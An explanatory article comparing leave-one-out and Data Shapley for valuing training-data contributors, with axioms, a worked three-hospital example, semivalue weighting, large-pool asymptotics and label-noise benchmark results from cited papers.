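# Data Shapley and leave-one-out for valuing, choosing and paying contributors of training data

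## Crediting several contributors for one trained model

Data valuation assigns each source of training data a number for how much it contributed to a machine-learning model. When several suppliers contribute data to one model, these numbers can be used to divide the revenue, decide whose data to buy next, or find the batch that makes the model worse. The two best-known rules are leave-one-out (LOO) and Data Shapley. LOO measures how much worse the model performs when it is trained without one supplier's data. Data Shapley measures how much adding a supplier's data changes the model's performance, averaged over every order in which the suppliers' data could be added.

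In a typical case, several hospitals pool patient records to train one classifier, a program that predicts whether a new patient is likely to develop some disease. No part of the classifier belongs to any one hospital, and dividing the credit by number of records would ignore what the records contain. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, took records from 22 health centres in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and valued each centre as one unit. For predicting colon cancer, with 3,180 people in the training data, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that its records made the classifier worse on average. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that its patients were unusual. Older people are more likely to develop colon cancer, and age was the strongest single predictor in the data as a whole, but the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham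 did not differ significantly.

The question also arises when the contributors are individual patients. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) described a data market they were building with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients submit part of their medical records, analysts pay to train models on them, and the market must then divide the payment among the patients in some defensible proportion. Below, a contributor is anyone who supplies training data and counts as one unit, whether a patient with one record or a hospital with thousands.

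### The score function

Before valuing each contributor's data, an analyst has to specify the training data and who supplied each part of it, the learning algorithm that turns the data into a model, and a measure of the model's performance on a validation set. The validation set is data kept out of training and used only to measure performance. Ghorbani and Zou treat the algorithm and the measure as black boxes, and they assume nothing about how the data were generated.

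For any group S of contributors, the score function v gives v(S), the score on the validation set of a model trained with the algorithm on that group's data alone. For a classifier, the score is often accuracy, the share of validation cases that the model gets right. For a model that predicts a quantity, it may be the negative of the average squared error, so that higher is still better.

The empty group also needs a score, v(∅), called the baseline. It is rarely zero, because a model with no training data can still give every patient the same answer and be right about some of them. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) sets the baseline to the performance of the best such constant prediction. Many papers set v(∅) = 0. This is harmless if they subtract the baseline from every group's score, because the differences between groups stay the same, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points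 out.

Those differences are the raw material of both rules. When contributor i joins a group S, its marginal contribution is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

where S ∪ {i} means the group S together with i. It can be negative, and it usually depends on who is already in the group. With n contributors in all, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups that i could join, hence 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, and a valuation rule has to boil them down to one number.

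### The two formulas

LOO keeps a single marginal contribution and ignores the rest. Write N for the group of all n contributors and N∖{i} for everyone except i. Then

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

The analyst trains once on everything, trains again without i, and takes the difference in score.

The Shapley value, φᵢ, uses every group. In its first form it is a weighted sum:

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! × (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!

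The sum Σ runs over all groups S that do not contain i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of contributors in S, and k! (k factorial) is the number of ways to order k things.

The weights look arbitrary until one writes the same value in terms of joining orders. Imagine that the contributors hand in their data one at a time. There are n! possible orders. For each of them, let P be the set of contributors who come before i. Then

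φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum now runs over all the orders. To get from this form to the earlier one, take a particular group S and count the orders in which exactly its members precede i. They can line up in |S|! ways, the contributors after i can line up in (n − 1 − |S|)! ways, and dividing the product by n! gives w(S).

In a random order, i is equally likely to land in any of the n places. The Shapley value therefore gives each size of group that i can join the same total weight, 1/n, and splits that weight evenly among the groups of that size. When i lands last, it joins N∖{i}, and the change in score is its LOO value, so the LOO value has weight 1/n in the Shapley value. The empty group also has weight 1/n, so raising the baseline v(∅) while leaving all other scores unchanged lowers every contributor's Shapley value equally. LOO values don't depend on the baseline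 when there are two or more contributors.

### The axioms, and where LOO fails

The case for the Shapley value rests less on the formula than on a theorem. Economists and machine-learning researchers usually state it with four axioms:

- Null player: a contributor that never changes the score, whatever group it joins, has value zero.
- Symmetry: two contributors that add the same amount to every group containing neither of them have equal values.
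- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, each contributor's value is the sum of its values under the two.
- Efficiency: the values of all contributors add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole gain over the baseline.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states this result with the baseline v(∅) included explicitly. The Shapley value satisfies efficiency because, in any one joining order, the marginal contributions are the successive steps from v(∅) to v(N), so they add up to the full gain, v(N) − v(∅). Averaging them over all the orders leaves that total unchanged.

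A standard argument shows that no other rule satisfies these conditions. With the baseline set to zero, the simplest kind of score function equals c when all members of a fixed group T are present and zero otherwise. Contributors outside T never change the score, so they get nothing. Members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts. By efficiency these amounts add up to c, so each member gets c/|T|. Every score function is a sum of these simple functions, one for each possible T, each with its own positive or negative c, so additivity determines each contributor's value.

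LOO meets three of the axioms. If i never changes the score, removing it from the full group changes nothing, so its value is zero. If i and j are interchangeable, the full group loses the same amount whichever of them leaves, so their values are equal. LOO also satisfies additivity, because when two score functions are added, each contributor's LOO values under them add too. LOO fails efficiency, because its values can sum to too much or too little. In the simple score function above, removing any one member of T lowers the score by c, so LOO credits every member with all of c. If either of two hospitals alone would lift the score as far as both do together, removing one does not lower the score, so LOO gives both of them zero. Rescaling the LOO values to the right total is impossible when they sum to zero, and otherwise it breaks additivity, because the scaling factor changes with the score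 function.

*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) explains that, without efficiency, the conditions of null player, symmetry and additivity allow a family of rules called semivalues. These rules average marginal contributions with fixed weights on group sizes, and they include both LOO and Shapley. Ghorbani and Zou had earlier written that LOO does not satisfy these three conditions, which they used to define equitable valuation, and that any rule satisfying them must be the Shapley value up to a constant factor. Both claims are mistaken, since LOO satisfies all three conditions and is not a multiple of the Shapley value.

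So efficiency matters a good deal, though not everyone thinks it is worth having. Kwon and Zou argue that it is inessential in machine learning, because multiplying all the values by a positive constant changes their total but not their ranking. Wang and Jia add that a score such as accuracy often has no direct relation to money. These are good arguments when the goal is to spot bad data, because only the ranking matters. They are weaker when a fixed sum has to be divided in full among the contributors.

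The name of the "efficiency" axiom can also mislead. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007), an introduction to the game theory of how groups share joint earnings, notes that the full group is not always the most productive arrangement. If the pool contains bad data, a smaller group of hospitals can outscore the full one, but a rule that satisfies the axiom still divides up only what the full group achieved.

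Additivity has little to do with fairness. Serrano regards it as a mathematical convenience and the least normative of the four axioms. But it is useful for analysis. Accuracy is an average over validation cases, so a hospital's value is the average of its values for the individual cases, and an analyst can see which patients its data helped to classify. Jia and colleagues similarly note that when data serves several applications, one can calculate its values for each application separately and add them. Readers who find additivity too weak a basis for payment can rely instead on a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, which Serrano recounts. Young replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with marginality, the principle that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games should get the same payoff in both. He showed that only the Shapley value satisfies marginality,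 symmetry and efficiency. LOO also satisfies marginality, so efficiency is the axiom that rules it out in both Young's set and Shapley's.

### What a value depends on

All of this takes v as given. The values change, often by a lot, if the learning algorithm, the score or the set of fellow contributors changes. James Zou said in Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021) that a Data Shapley value is not intrinsic to a piece of data and "isn't permanent and persistent". For example, blood-sugar readings may be worth more than blood-pressure readings for predicting diabetes, but less for predicting heart disease.

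Two reasonable scores for the same task can rank training examples differently. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, computed Shapley values for individual training examples in eight public datasets, once with accuracy as the score and once with F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.95 on one dataset, 0.38 on another, and −0.47 on a dataset about credit, where examples that ranked high under accuracy tended to rank low under F1.

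Even when everyone agrees on the learning algorithm, the analyst may have to choose how to score groups that are too small for it. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, give the example of an ordinary regression with 1,000 records and 100 explanatory variables. The regression has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records, but the Shapley formula requires a score for every group, however small. The analyst could use a modified regression for small groups or give them the same score as the empty group. Both choices are defensible and leave the final model unchanged, but they can change the contributors' values. On a credit dataset, Diehl and Wilson found that changing the size below which groups count as empty could move the median individual's payout by about five times the average payout. LOO avoids this problem because it needs only the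 scores of the full group and of the groups with one contributor missing.

Wang and Jia note that a data point loses value when similar points are added to the training set. If a hospital has the only records of a rare condition, the value of its data can fall when another hospital with such records joins, even though its own data hasn't changed. The axioms don't prevent this, because they govern how to divide credit within a single game, where the players and scores are already fixed.

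### Origins

LOO grew out of regression diagnostics. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed measuring each data point's influence by deleting it, refitting the regression and seeing how far the estimated coefficients moved. He also showed how to calculate this from the original fit, without a new regression for each point. In a set of US employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year that fitted the regression worst, 1956, had little influence on the estimates, while 1951 had the most. Cook's distance is never negative, so it shows how far a point moved the estimates but not whether it improved them. LOO in data valuation measures the change in a performance score, which can be positive or negative.

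The Shapley value was originally a measure of what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley derived it in *A value for n-person games* (1953) as the unique answer that satisfies three axioms. Modern versions have four because they separate two conditions, efficiency and the null player, that Shapley combined in one axiom. His combined axiom requires any group that includes everyone who affects the outcome to share exactly what that group is worth. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

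Before 2019, researchers had used the Shapley value to choose input variables for models, and a few had applied it to personal data in settings simple enough for an explicit formula. That year, two teams applied it to the training data of machine-learning models in general. Jia and colleagues concentrated on approximation, because an exact calculation requires scoring every possible group. Ghorbani and Zou named the rule in the conference version of their paper, *Data Shapley* (2019), and compared it with LOO, until then the usual method, on medical, image and synthetic data.

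## What each rule pays for

In an invented example, three hospitals, A, B and C, pool their records to train one classifier. A and B hold clean and nearly identical data. C's data is noisy, with many wrong diagnoses. A group's score, v, is its gain in accuracy over the baseline, in percentage points, so the empty group has v(∅) = 0.

| Group | Gain |
|---|---|
| A | 30 |
| B | 30 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 32 |
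| A and C | 28 |
| B and C | 28 |
| A, B and C | 31 |

Either clean hospital alone gives the model most of its score, and adding the other raises it by only 2 points. C's records improve the score when there is no other data, but they lower the score of any group that already has clean data.

LOO compares the full group with the three pairs. Without A the score falls from 31 to 28, so A's LOO value is 3, and B's is the same. Without C the score rises from 31 to 32, so C's LOO value is −1. The three values add up to 5, although the pool gained 31.

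Calculating the Shapley value requires all seven scores. The table below lists the six orders in which the hospitals could join and what each hospital adds when it joins.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 2 | −1 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 3 | −2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 30 | −1 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 30 | −2 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 3 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 18 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 14.33 | 14.33 | 2.33 |

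Every row adds up to 31, so the averages do too.

The LOO values look odd because they are tiny for A and B, which supply nearly all of the accuracy. C's Shapley value also looks odd, since it is positive even though the model is better without C.

### Why A and B have low LOO values

Hospitals A and B have much the same records, so the score drops little if only one of them leaves. Their LOO values add up to 6 points, but an analyst who dropped both because each seemed dispensable would lower the score by 21 points, from 31 to 10.

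A's LOO value therefore depends heavily on whether B is in the pool. Without B, it would be 18 (28 minus 10) instead of 3, even though A's data would be the same. A's Shapley value would also rise, but proportionally much less, from 14.33 to 24.

Both values also depend on who counts as one contributor. If A and B merged into a single hospital, its LOO value would be 21, far above the 6 they have separately. Its Shapley value would be 26.5, slightly below their separate total of 28.67. A and B therefore gain from merging under LOO and from staying separate under Shapley. This becomes a practical problem once contributors can split or copy their data on purpose.

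A's leave-one-out value of 3 points is useful to a buyer who already has B and C and is deciding whether to renew A's contract, because the buyer would lose 3 points by not renewing. But it is a poor measure of A's share of the credit for the 31 points.

### Why C has a positive Shapley value

C's value is positive only because of the two orders in which it joins first, where it adds 10 points compared with having no data. In the other four orders, it lowers the score.

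The result therefore depends on how well a model does when trained on C's data alone. If that model gained x points over the baseline and the other scores stayed the same, C's Shapley value would be (x − 3)/3, which is zero at x = 3 and negative below that. C's LOO value would be −1 for every x.

The possibility of C being the only supplier is irrelevant to a buyer who can get A's or B's data. Without C, A and B would share 32 points, 16 each. With C in the pool, they get 14.33 each, a total loss of 3.33, of which 2.33 goes to C and 1 is lost accuracy. The two clean hospitals, A and B, are better off keeping C out, but an analyst who kept every contributor with a positive Shapley value would include it.

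There is still a case for C's 2.33 if hospitals commit their data before anyone knows who else will join. Each hospital is then in much the same position as a player in Shapley's model, who joins a group formed at random. The case is weaker once all three have joined and their scores are known.

Ghorbani and Zou found a negative Shapley value for the Nottingham health centre, but this does not establish that removing Nottingham from the full pool of 22 centres would have improved the model. The LOO value directly measures the effect of that removal.

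### Substitutes and complements

One calculation explains both oddities. It splits the score into the simple functions from the uniqueness argument for the Shapley value, each of which adds a fixed amount when every member of a particular group is present. Game theorists call these amounts Harsanyi dividends. A group's dividend is its score minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. For A and B together, that is 32 − 30 − 30 = −28.

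| Group | Dividend |
|---|---|
| A | 30 |
| B | 30 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | −28 |
| A and C | −12 |
| B and C | −12 |
| A, B and C | 13 |

A contributor's LOO value is the sum of the dividends of every group it belongs to. Its Shapley value is the same sum, but with each dividend divided by the size of the group. For A:

LOO: 30 − 28 − 12 + 13 = 3

Shapley: 30 − 28/2 − 12/2 + 13/3 = 14.33

A and B are substitutes, so together they achieve less than the sum of what each achieves alone. Their overlap is worth 28 points. LOO subtracts the full 28 from each of them, while Shapley subtracts 14 from each. Likewise, LOO subtracts two full overlaps of 12 from C, while Shapley subtracts 6 for each overlap.

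A negative dividend can reflect harm as well as overlap, and neither rule separates the two. If C's data only repeated what A's already contained, their joint dividend would be −10, because C would add nothing to A. The actual figure is −12, and the extra 2 points are damage from C's wrong diagnoses.

The gap between the rules widens as the number of substitutes grows. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) analyses a simple model in which training examples fall into clusters. The first example from a cluster adds a fixed amount u to the score, and further examples from that cluster add nothing. Every example in a cluster of two or more therefore has a LOO value of zero. Its Shapley value is u divided by the number of examples in the cluster, because only the example that comes first adds u, and each is equally likely to come first. In the paper's illustration,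 which has eight examples in clusters of 3, 2, 2 and 1, only the example in the cluster of 1 has a LOO value above zero.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) reaches the same two formulas for what it calls modes of the data. It notes that if every mode has at least two examples, all the leave-one-out values are zero, so picking the examples with the highest values means choosing arbitrarily among ties.

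The Shapley values in this model can also be uninformative. Brajovic and colleagues show that every training example has the same Shapley value if the test cases are spread over the clusters in the same proportions as the training examples. A hospital's total would then be proportional to its number of records. But the model leaves out wrong labels and assumes that a single example is as useful as its whole cluster, which is rarely true of real clusters.

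Substitutes can also reverse a ranking. Suppose hospital C held clean records of a rare condition that added 5 points to any group. C would have a value of 5 under both rules, while A and B would each have a LOO value of 2 and a Shapley value of 16. C would therefore rank first under LOO and last under Shapley.

Complements achieve more together than apart, so their joint dividend is positive. Suppose one hospital has scans and another has the diagnoses for those scans. Neither can train a classifier alone, but together they gain 20 points. Each has a LOO value of 20, because the whole gain disappears if either leaves, and a Shapley value of 10. If ten contributors were all indispensable to the same gain, their LOO values would add up to ten times that gain. Paying each contributor the full loss their departure would cause would therefore exceed any fixed fund once there were enough of them.

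### When LOO is below Shapley

Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) generalize this contrast in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, a study of payments in data markets. They write that LOO pays less than Shapley when the score is sub-additive, as when contributors are very similar, and more when it is super-additive, as when a task needs several complementary sources. A score is sub-additive if two groups with no shared members never score more together than the sum of their separate scores, and super-additive if they never score less.

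Sub-additivity does not guarantee that a contributor's LOO value is at most its Shapley value, though the intuition behind that claim is sound. Suppose three interchangeable contributors score 1 alone, 1 in pairs and 2 all together. This score is sub-additive, since 1 ≤ 1 + 1 when two contributors combine and 2 ≤ 1 + 1 when the third joins a pair. In any order, the first contributor adds 1, the second adds 0 and the third adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of 2/3. Each contributor's LOO value is higher, at 2 − 1 = 1.

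The claim about super-additive scores fails in a similar way. If each of three contributors scores 0 alone, any two together score 1, and all three together score 1, the score is super-additive. Yet every LOO value is 0 and every Shapley value is 1/3.

What does guarantee the result is diminishing returns, the condition that a contributor's marginal contribution never grows as the group it joins grows. Formally, if S is part of T and i belongs to neither, then

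v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

In any joining order, the contributors before i are some or all of the others. If marginal contributions never grow as more contributors join, i therefore adds at least as much in that order as it would by joining all the others, which is its LOO value. Its Shapley value is an average of these amounts, so it is also at least the LOO value. If marginal contributions never shrink, the same reasoning shows that the Shapley value is at most the LOO value.

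If v(∅) = 0, diminishing returns implies sub-additivity, but the converse is false. For example, suppose the score is 1 with one contributor, 1 with two and 2 with three. This score is sub-additive, but the third contributor adds more than the second, so it doesn't have diminishing returns.

The hospital example also slightly violates diminishing returns. B adds 2 points to A's data but 3 points to A's and C's together, because its clean records offset some of C's errors. LOO values are still below Shapley values for all three hospitals, so diminishing returns is sufficient for that result but not necessary. The condition is worth checking before relying on it, since any pool with bad data may break it. Clean data can be worth more when there are errors to dilute.

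### Semivalues as weights on group sizes

LOO and Shapley differ only in which sizes of group they count. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, write every semivalue in a form that makes this plain. Let zᵢ(k) be contributor i's average marginal contribution to groups of k others. Then a semivalue is

a₀zᵢ(0) + a₁zᵢ(1) + … + aₙ₋₁zᵢ(n − 1),

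where the weights a₀ to aₙ₋₁ are the same for every contributor, none is negative, and they add up to 1. Shapley sets every weight to 1/n. LOO sets the last one to 1 and the rest to zero. For the three hospitals:

| Size of group joined | A or B adds, on average | C adds, on average | Shapley weight | LOO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |

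A and B add more than C at every group size, so every semivalue ranks them above C. But the sign of C's value depends on how the semivalue weights the sizes. A semivalue that puts no weight on the empty group gives C a negative value, however it divides the weight between the other two sizes. One that puts all its weight on the empty group gives C 10 points.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) treats the weights as probabilities. The semivalue is the expected amount a contributor adds to a random group whose size is drawn according to the weights. Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley is a family of rules with two parameters that shift the probabilities towards small or large groups. The Banzhaf value makes every group equally likely, which puts most of the weight on medium-sized groups.

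Shapley gives equal weight to each group size, so individual groups of different sizes can get very different weights. With 22 contributors, as in the UK Biobank example, there are 352,716 possible groups of ten others that a contributor could join. Shapley gives all of those groups combined 1/22 of the weight, the same as it gives the empty group, whose score is that of a model with no data.

Under diminishing returns, the choice of weights has a predictable effect because, as Han and colleagues prove, zᵢ(k) never rises as k grows. Diminishing returns lets us compare two groups only when one contains the other, so a contributor may still add more to a particular group of five than to an unrelated group of four. The proof therefore pairs each group of k with every group of k + 1 that contains it. Within each pair, i adds no more to the larger group than to the smaller one. Every group of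 a given size appears in the same number of pairs, so the same inequality holds for the averages.

Moving weight from larger groups to smaller ones therefore never lowers anyone's value. LOO puts all its weight on the largest group, so it gives the lowest value of any semivalue. The highest value is what the contributor could achieve alone. Choosing a semivalue between these extremes largely means deciding how much to pay for data that someone else could also have supplied.

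### Many contributors

What happens to the two rules as the pool grows depends on how fast marginal contributions shrink.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, work this out for one kind of score. They keep one contributor's dataset fixed and add more and more others, drawn independently from a common population. They assume that the score is a smooth function of the average features of the pooled data. When contributor i joins, its records shift that average slightly, and the shift gets smaller as the pool gets bigger. For a group of k others, i's marginal contribution is approximately

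mᵢcᵢ / (k × m̄).

Here mᵢ is the number of examples that i supplies, and m̄ is the average number that the others supply. The signal cᵢ measures how much i's data differs from the population in directions that affect the score. It is positive if i's data moves the average towards a better score and negative if it moves the average towards a worse one.

The Shapley value averages this over all group sizes. The factor 1/k turns into a harmonic number, Hₙ₋₁ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), and for n contributors in all the result is

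φᵢ ≈ (mᵢcᵢ / m̄) × Hₙ₋₁ / n.

If cᵢ is not zero, the Shapley value shrinks like log n / n, because Hₙ₋₁ grows like log n. Tamine and colleagues prove that the average error of this approximation is at most of order 1/n.

The same expansion also yields a formula for LOO, though this is a deduction from their work and not one of their theorems. The LOO value is the marginal contribution to n − 1 others, so

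LOOᵢ ≈ (mᵢcᵢ / m̄) × 1 / (n − 1).

The main term of the Shapley value is Hₙ₋₁(n − 1)/n times that of LOO, which is roughly the harmonic number Hₙ₋₁. This factor is about 5.1 for 100 contributors and 7.5 for 1,000. It is the same for every contributor, and both main terms are proportional to mᵢcᵢ, so both give the same ranking.

That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the error in the Shapley formula can be of order 1/n, the size of the LOO value itself. Relative to the Shapley value, the error shrinks only like 1/log n, so two contributors with similar signals can easily swap places in the ranking. The LOO formula is more accurate, with an error of order 1/n^1.5 by the bounds used in Tamine and colleagues' proof.

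Leave-one-out (LOO) and Shapley differ more in their totals, again by deduction. The signal compares a contributor with the population, so mᵢcᵢ averages to zero over that population and the main terms largely cancel in the sum. In a large pool, the LOO values therefore add up to almost nothing. The Shapley values must still add up to the whole gain, v(N) − v(∅), so nearly all of the money in a full division of the gain comes from the "error" term. The main term shows who is better or worse than average, but very little about what an average contributor should get.

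Part of the reason is that Tamine and colleagues assume a score that depends on the mix of the data and not on the amount, so ten copies of a dataset score the same as one. Most real models improve with more data, even if the mix stays the same. Tamine and colleagues caution that their assumptions do not cover every practical case, especially scores from complex training procedures.

Marginal contributions may also shrink at different rates for different contributors. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes that an example's expected marginal contribution to a dataset of size k is a constant divided by a power of k, and that both the constant and the exponent can vary between examples. If the exponents differ, Data Shapley and leave-one-out can produce different rankings even in a very large pool.

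Suppose 100 contributors supply one example each. One of them adds 10/k points to a group of k others, and another adds 2/√k. The first adds more to groups smaller than 25, and the second adds more to larger ones. Their leave-one-out values are 0.10 and 0.20 points. Their Shapley values, leaving out the empty group, are 0.52 and 0.37, so the two methods rank them in opposite order.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, compare the two rules without assuming any particular form for the marginal contributions. They consider stable learning algorithms, for which removing one example from a training set of size s changes the loss on any validation case by at most C/s, for some constant C. The score is the negative of the average loss, and each contributor supplies one example. They show that the values of any two contributors can differ by at most

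C / (n − 1) under LOO, and

C × (1 + log(n − 1)) / (n − 1) under Shapley.

The extra logarithm has the same origin as the harmonic number above. The difference between two LOO values depends on a single swap of one example for another in a training set of size n − 1. The difference between two Shapley values averages such swaps over training sets of every size from 1 to n − 1, and a swap can matter far more in a small one. (With stability defined by removal, a swap is a removal plus an addition, so both limits should strictly be twice as large. The comparison between them stays the same.)

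Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for differentially private training, which deliberately limits how much any one example can affect the model. The limit on differences in LOO values depends on the privacy guarantee at nearly the full size of the training set. For Shapley values, the limit is an average over all smaller sizes, where the guarantee is typically weaker and single examples affect the model more.

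They conclude that the Shapley value has a better chance of telling good data from bad in a large pool. The limits alone cannot establish that, because they are upper limits, and a rule with a higher limit may still produce values that are just as close together. The expansion by Tamine and colleagues is better evidence, since it estimates the values themselves. At 100 contributors, its main terms differ by a factor of 5.1 and the two upper limits by a factor of 5.6.

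## How label noise affects the two values

To test whether a valuation rule separates good data from bad, researchers usually flip some labels at random, compute the values, and check how many of the flipped examples rank near the bottom. Data Shapley mostly does better on this test than LOO because it includes each example's effect on small groups of training data, where a single wrong label does the most harm.

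### Why a wrong label matters most in a small group

Suppose five patients have the same symptoms and the same disease, but one of their records gives the wrong diagnosis. The classifier predicts whichever diagnosis is more common in its training data, and guesses if there is a tie or no data. With no data, its accuracy on such patients is 50%.

If the wrong record joins first, accuracy falls from 50% to zero. If it joins one right record, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. If it joins two or more, nothing changes, because the right records outvote it. The wrong record is equally likely to join in any of the five positions, so its Shapley value is −(50 + 50)/5 = −20 points. The values must add up to the total gain of 50 points, so the four right records get 17.5 each. Every LOO value is zero, including the wrong record's, because no single removal changes the majority.

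Even when LOO values in real datasets are not exactly zero, they are often too small to measure. With 1,000 validation cases, accuracy changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and removing one training example may change it by a step or two, if at all. Retraining a neural network from a different random starting point can easily change accuracy by more than that.

Kwon and Zou took training sets of 200 examples, flipped 10% of the labels, and compared how much clean and mislabelled examples added, on average, to groups of each size. The gap was wide in small groups but closed as the groups grew. Above a size of 150, the 95% confidence bands for the two kinds of example overlapped in every dataset. Leave-one-out uses only the largest size, while Data Shapley puts about three quarters of its weight on sizes of 150 or less.

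They also offer a theoretical reason. Fix one example and draw the rest of the training set at random. The example's average marginal contribution at size j, counting itself, then varies from draw to draw with a variance of about

j²ζ₁ / n,

where ζ₁ measures how much the marginal contribution depends on any one other member of the group. The expected contribution usually shrinks as j grows, so Kwon and Zou expect the ratio of signal to noise to fall. The theorem alone doesn't establish this. It covers only sizes that grow more slowly than the square root of n, which is about 14 when n is 200, and ζ₁ can itself shrink as groups grow. The better evidence is their simulations with 500 examples, in which the ratio generally fell with group size for both regression and classification.

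Their remedy is to set the two parameters of Beta Shapley, α and β, so that small groups count for more. The method forms the random group that an example joins by drawing a probability t from a Beta distribution with mean β/(α + β), then including each other example with probability t. Data Shapley is Beta(1, 1), so with 200 examples the group has about 100 members on average, compared with about 12 under Beta(16, 1). Raising β instead moves the method towards LOO.

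### Tests on single examples

Ghorbani and Zou compared the two rules in 2019 on three small tasks:

- Spam: 3,000 emails, 600 with flipped labels, and a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies.
- Flowers: 1,000 photographs of five kinds of flower, 100 of them mislabelled, and a logistic regression.
- Clothing: 1,000 pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, 100 of them mislabelled, and a small neural network that told T-shirts and tops from shirts.

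Ghorbani and Zou then inspected the labels from the lowest value to the highest. Data Shapley needed the fewest inspections to find the wrong labels. LOO did reasonably well on the flowers but about as badly as random inspection on the other two tasks. The three mislabelled flowers they show have Shapley values between −0.0040 and −0.0048. The average over all 1,000 photographs cannot be above 0.001, because accuracy cannot rise by more than 1 in total, so these three were harmful by a wide margin.

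Wu and colleagues ran the clothing test with a three-layer network and also found that every Shapley-based method beat the LOO-based ones.

Two papers from 2022 tested many more datasets. Kwon and Zou flipped 10% of the labels in 15 datasets and trained logistic regressions. They split the values into two clusters and flagged every example whose value was below the lower cluster's centre. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed wrong labels and false alarms, was 0.458 for Beta(16, 1), 0.411 for Data Shapley and 0.178 for LOO. Flagging every example would have scored 0.18, so LOO gave essentially no information about which labels were wrong.

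Using only small groups also has a drawback. A rule that counted only what an example adds to a group of one scored 0.442, a little below Beta(16, 1), because models often fail to train on so few examples. The best weights for finding wrong labels are also not the best for every task. When Kwon and Zou removed the lowest-valued examples from the full training set and retrained, Data Shapley did slightly better than the other rules.

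Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022), in *CS-SHAPLEY*, shuffled 20% of the labels in nine datasets. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to judge the whole ranking instead of a single cut-off. That area is 1 if all the wrong labels come first and about 0.20 if the order is random. With logistic regression, Data Shapley beat LOO on all nine datasets, averaging 0.65 against 0.25.

Schoch and colleagues also changed the score function. An example can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on its own class, which suggests that its label may be wrong. Their score therefore multiplies accuracy on the example's own class by a factor that grows with accuracy on the other classes. With logistic regression, Shapley values based on this score identified wrong labels better than ordinary Data Shapley on seven of the nine datasets. Some of the Shapley value's apparent weakness may therefore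 come from using plain accuracy as the score.

*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common benchmark and compared eleven valuation methods on training sets of 1,000 examples, with 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the labels flipped. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley were clearly better than random values, while LOO and the Banzhaf value were about the same as random. The Banzhaf result fits the explanation above, because with 1,000 examples the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight on groups of around 500, where one label rarely matters.

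Data-OOB was the best at finding wrong labels. It trains many models on random resamples of the data and checks whether the models trained without an example predict its label, rather than measuring the example's contribution to a score. On one dataset with 20% noise, its F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the second-best method, KNN-Shapley, and 0.29 for random values. KNN-Shapley calculates Shapley values for a simple nearest-neighbour classifier. There are therefore better tools than LOO or Data Shapley for someone who only wants to find wrong labels.

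### Where the results conflict

*LossVal* (Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar benchmark with small neural networks and found a much smaller gap between the two rules. Averaged over classification datasets and noise levels from 5 to 20%, Data Shapley had an F1 of 0.212 and LOO 0.173.

| Test | Wrong labels | Model | Measure | Score with no information | LOO | Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
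| Kwon and Zou | 10% | Logistic regression | F1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Schoch and colleagues | 20% | Logistic regression | Area under curve | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Wibiral and colleagues | 5–20% | Small neural network | F1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The no-information figures are calculations of what someone would score by flagging every example or ranking them at random. In the third row, the two rules come out close because Data Shapley did no better than flagging every example, not because LOO did well.

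A likely cause is that Wibiral and colleagues gave each network in these baselines only five passes over its data. With a group of a few examples, five passes make only a handful of small adjustments to a random network, which may never learn the wrong label. Data Shapley then loses the advantage it gets from small groups. Logistic regression has less of this problem because its training normally runs until it reaches the best fit. Wibiral and colleagues also found that Data-OOB did better with logistic regression than with their networks.

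The regression results are harder to interpret because Data Shapley, LOO and five other methods, including Data-OOB, all scored 0.002. Such uniform near-zero scores suggest a problem with the test, perhaps in how it turns values into flags, and are little evidence about the methods themselves.

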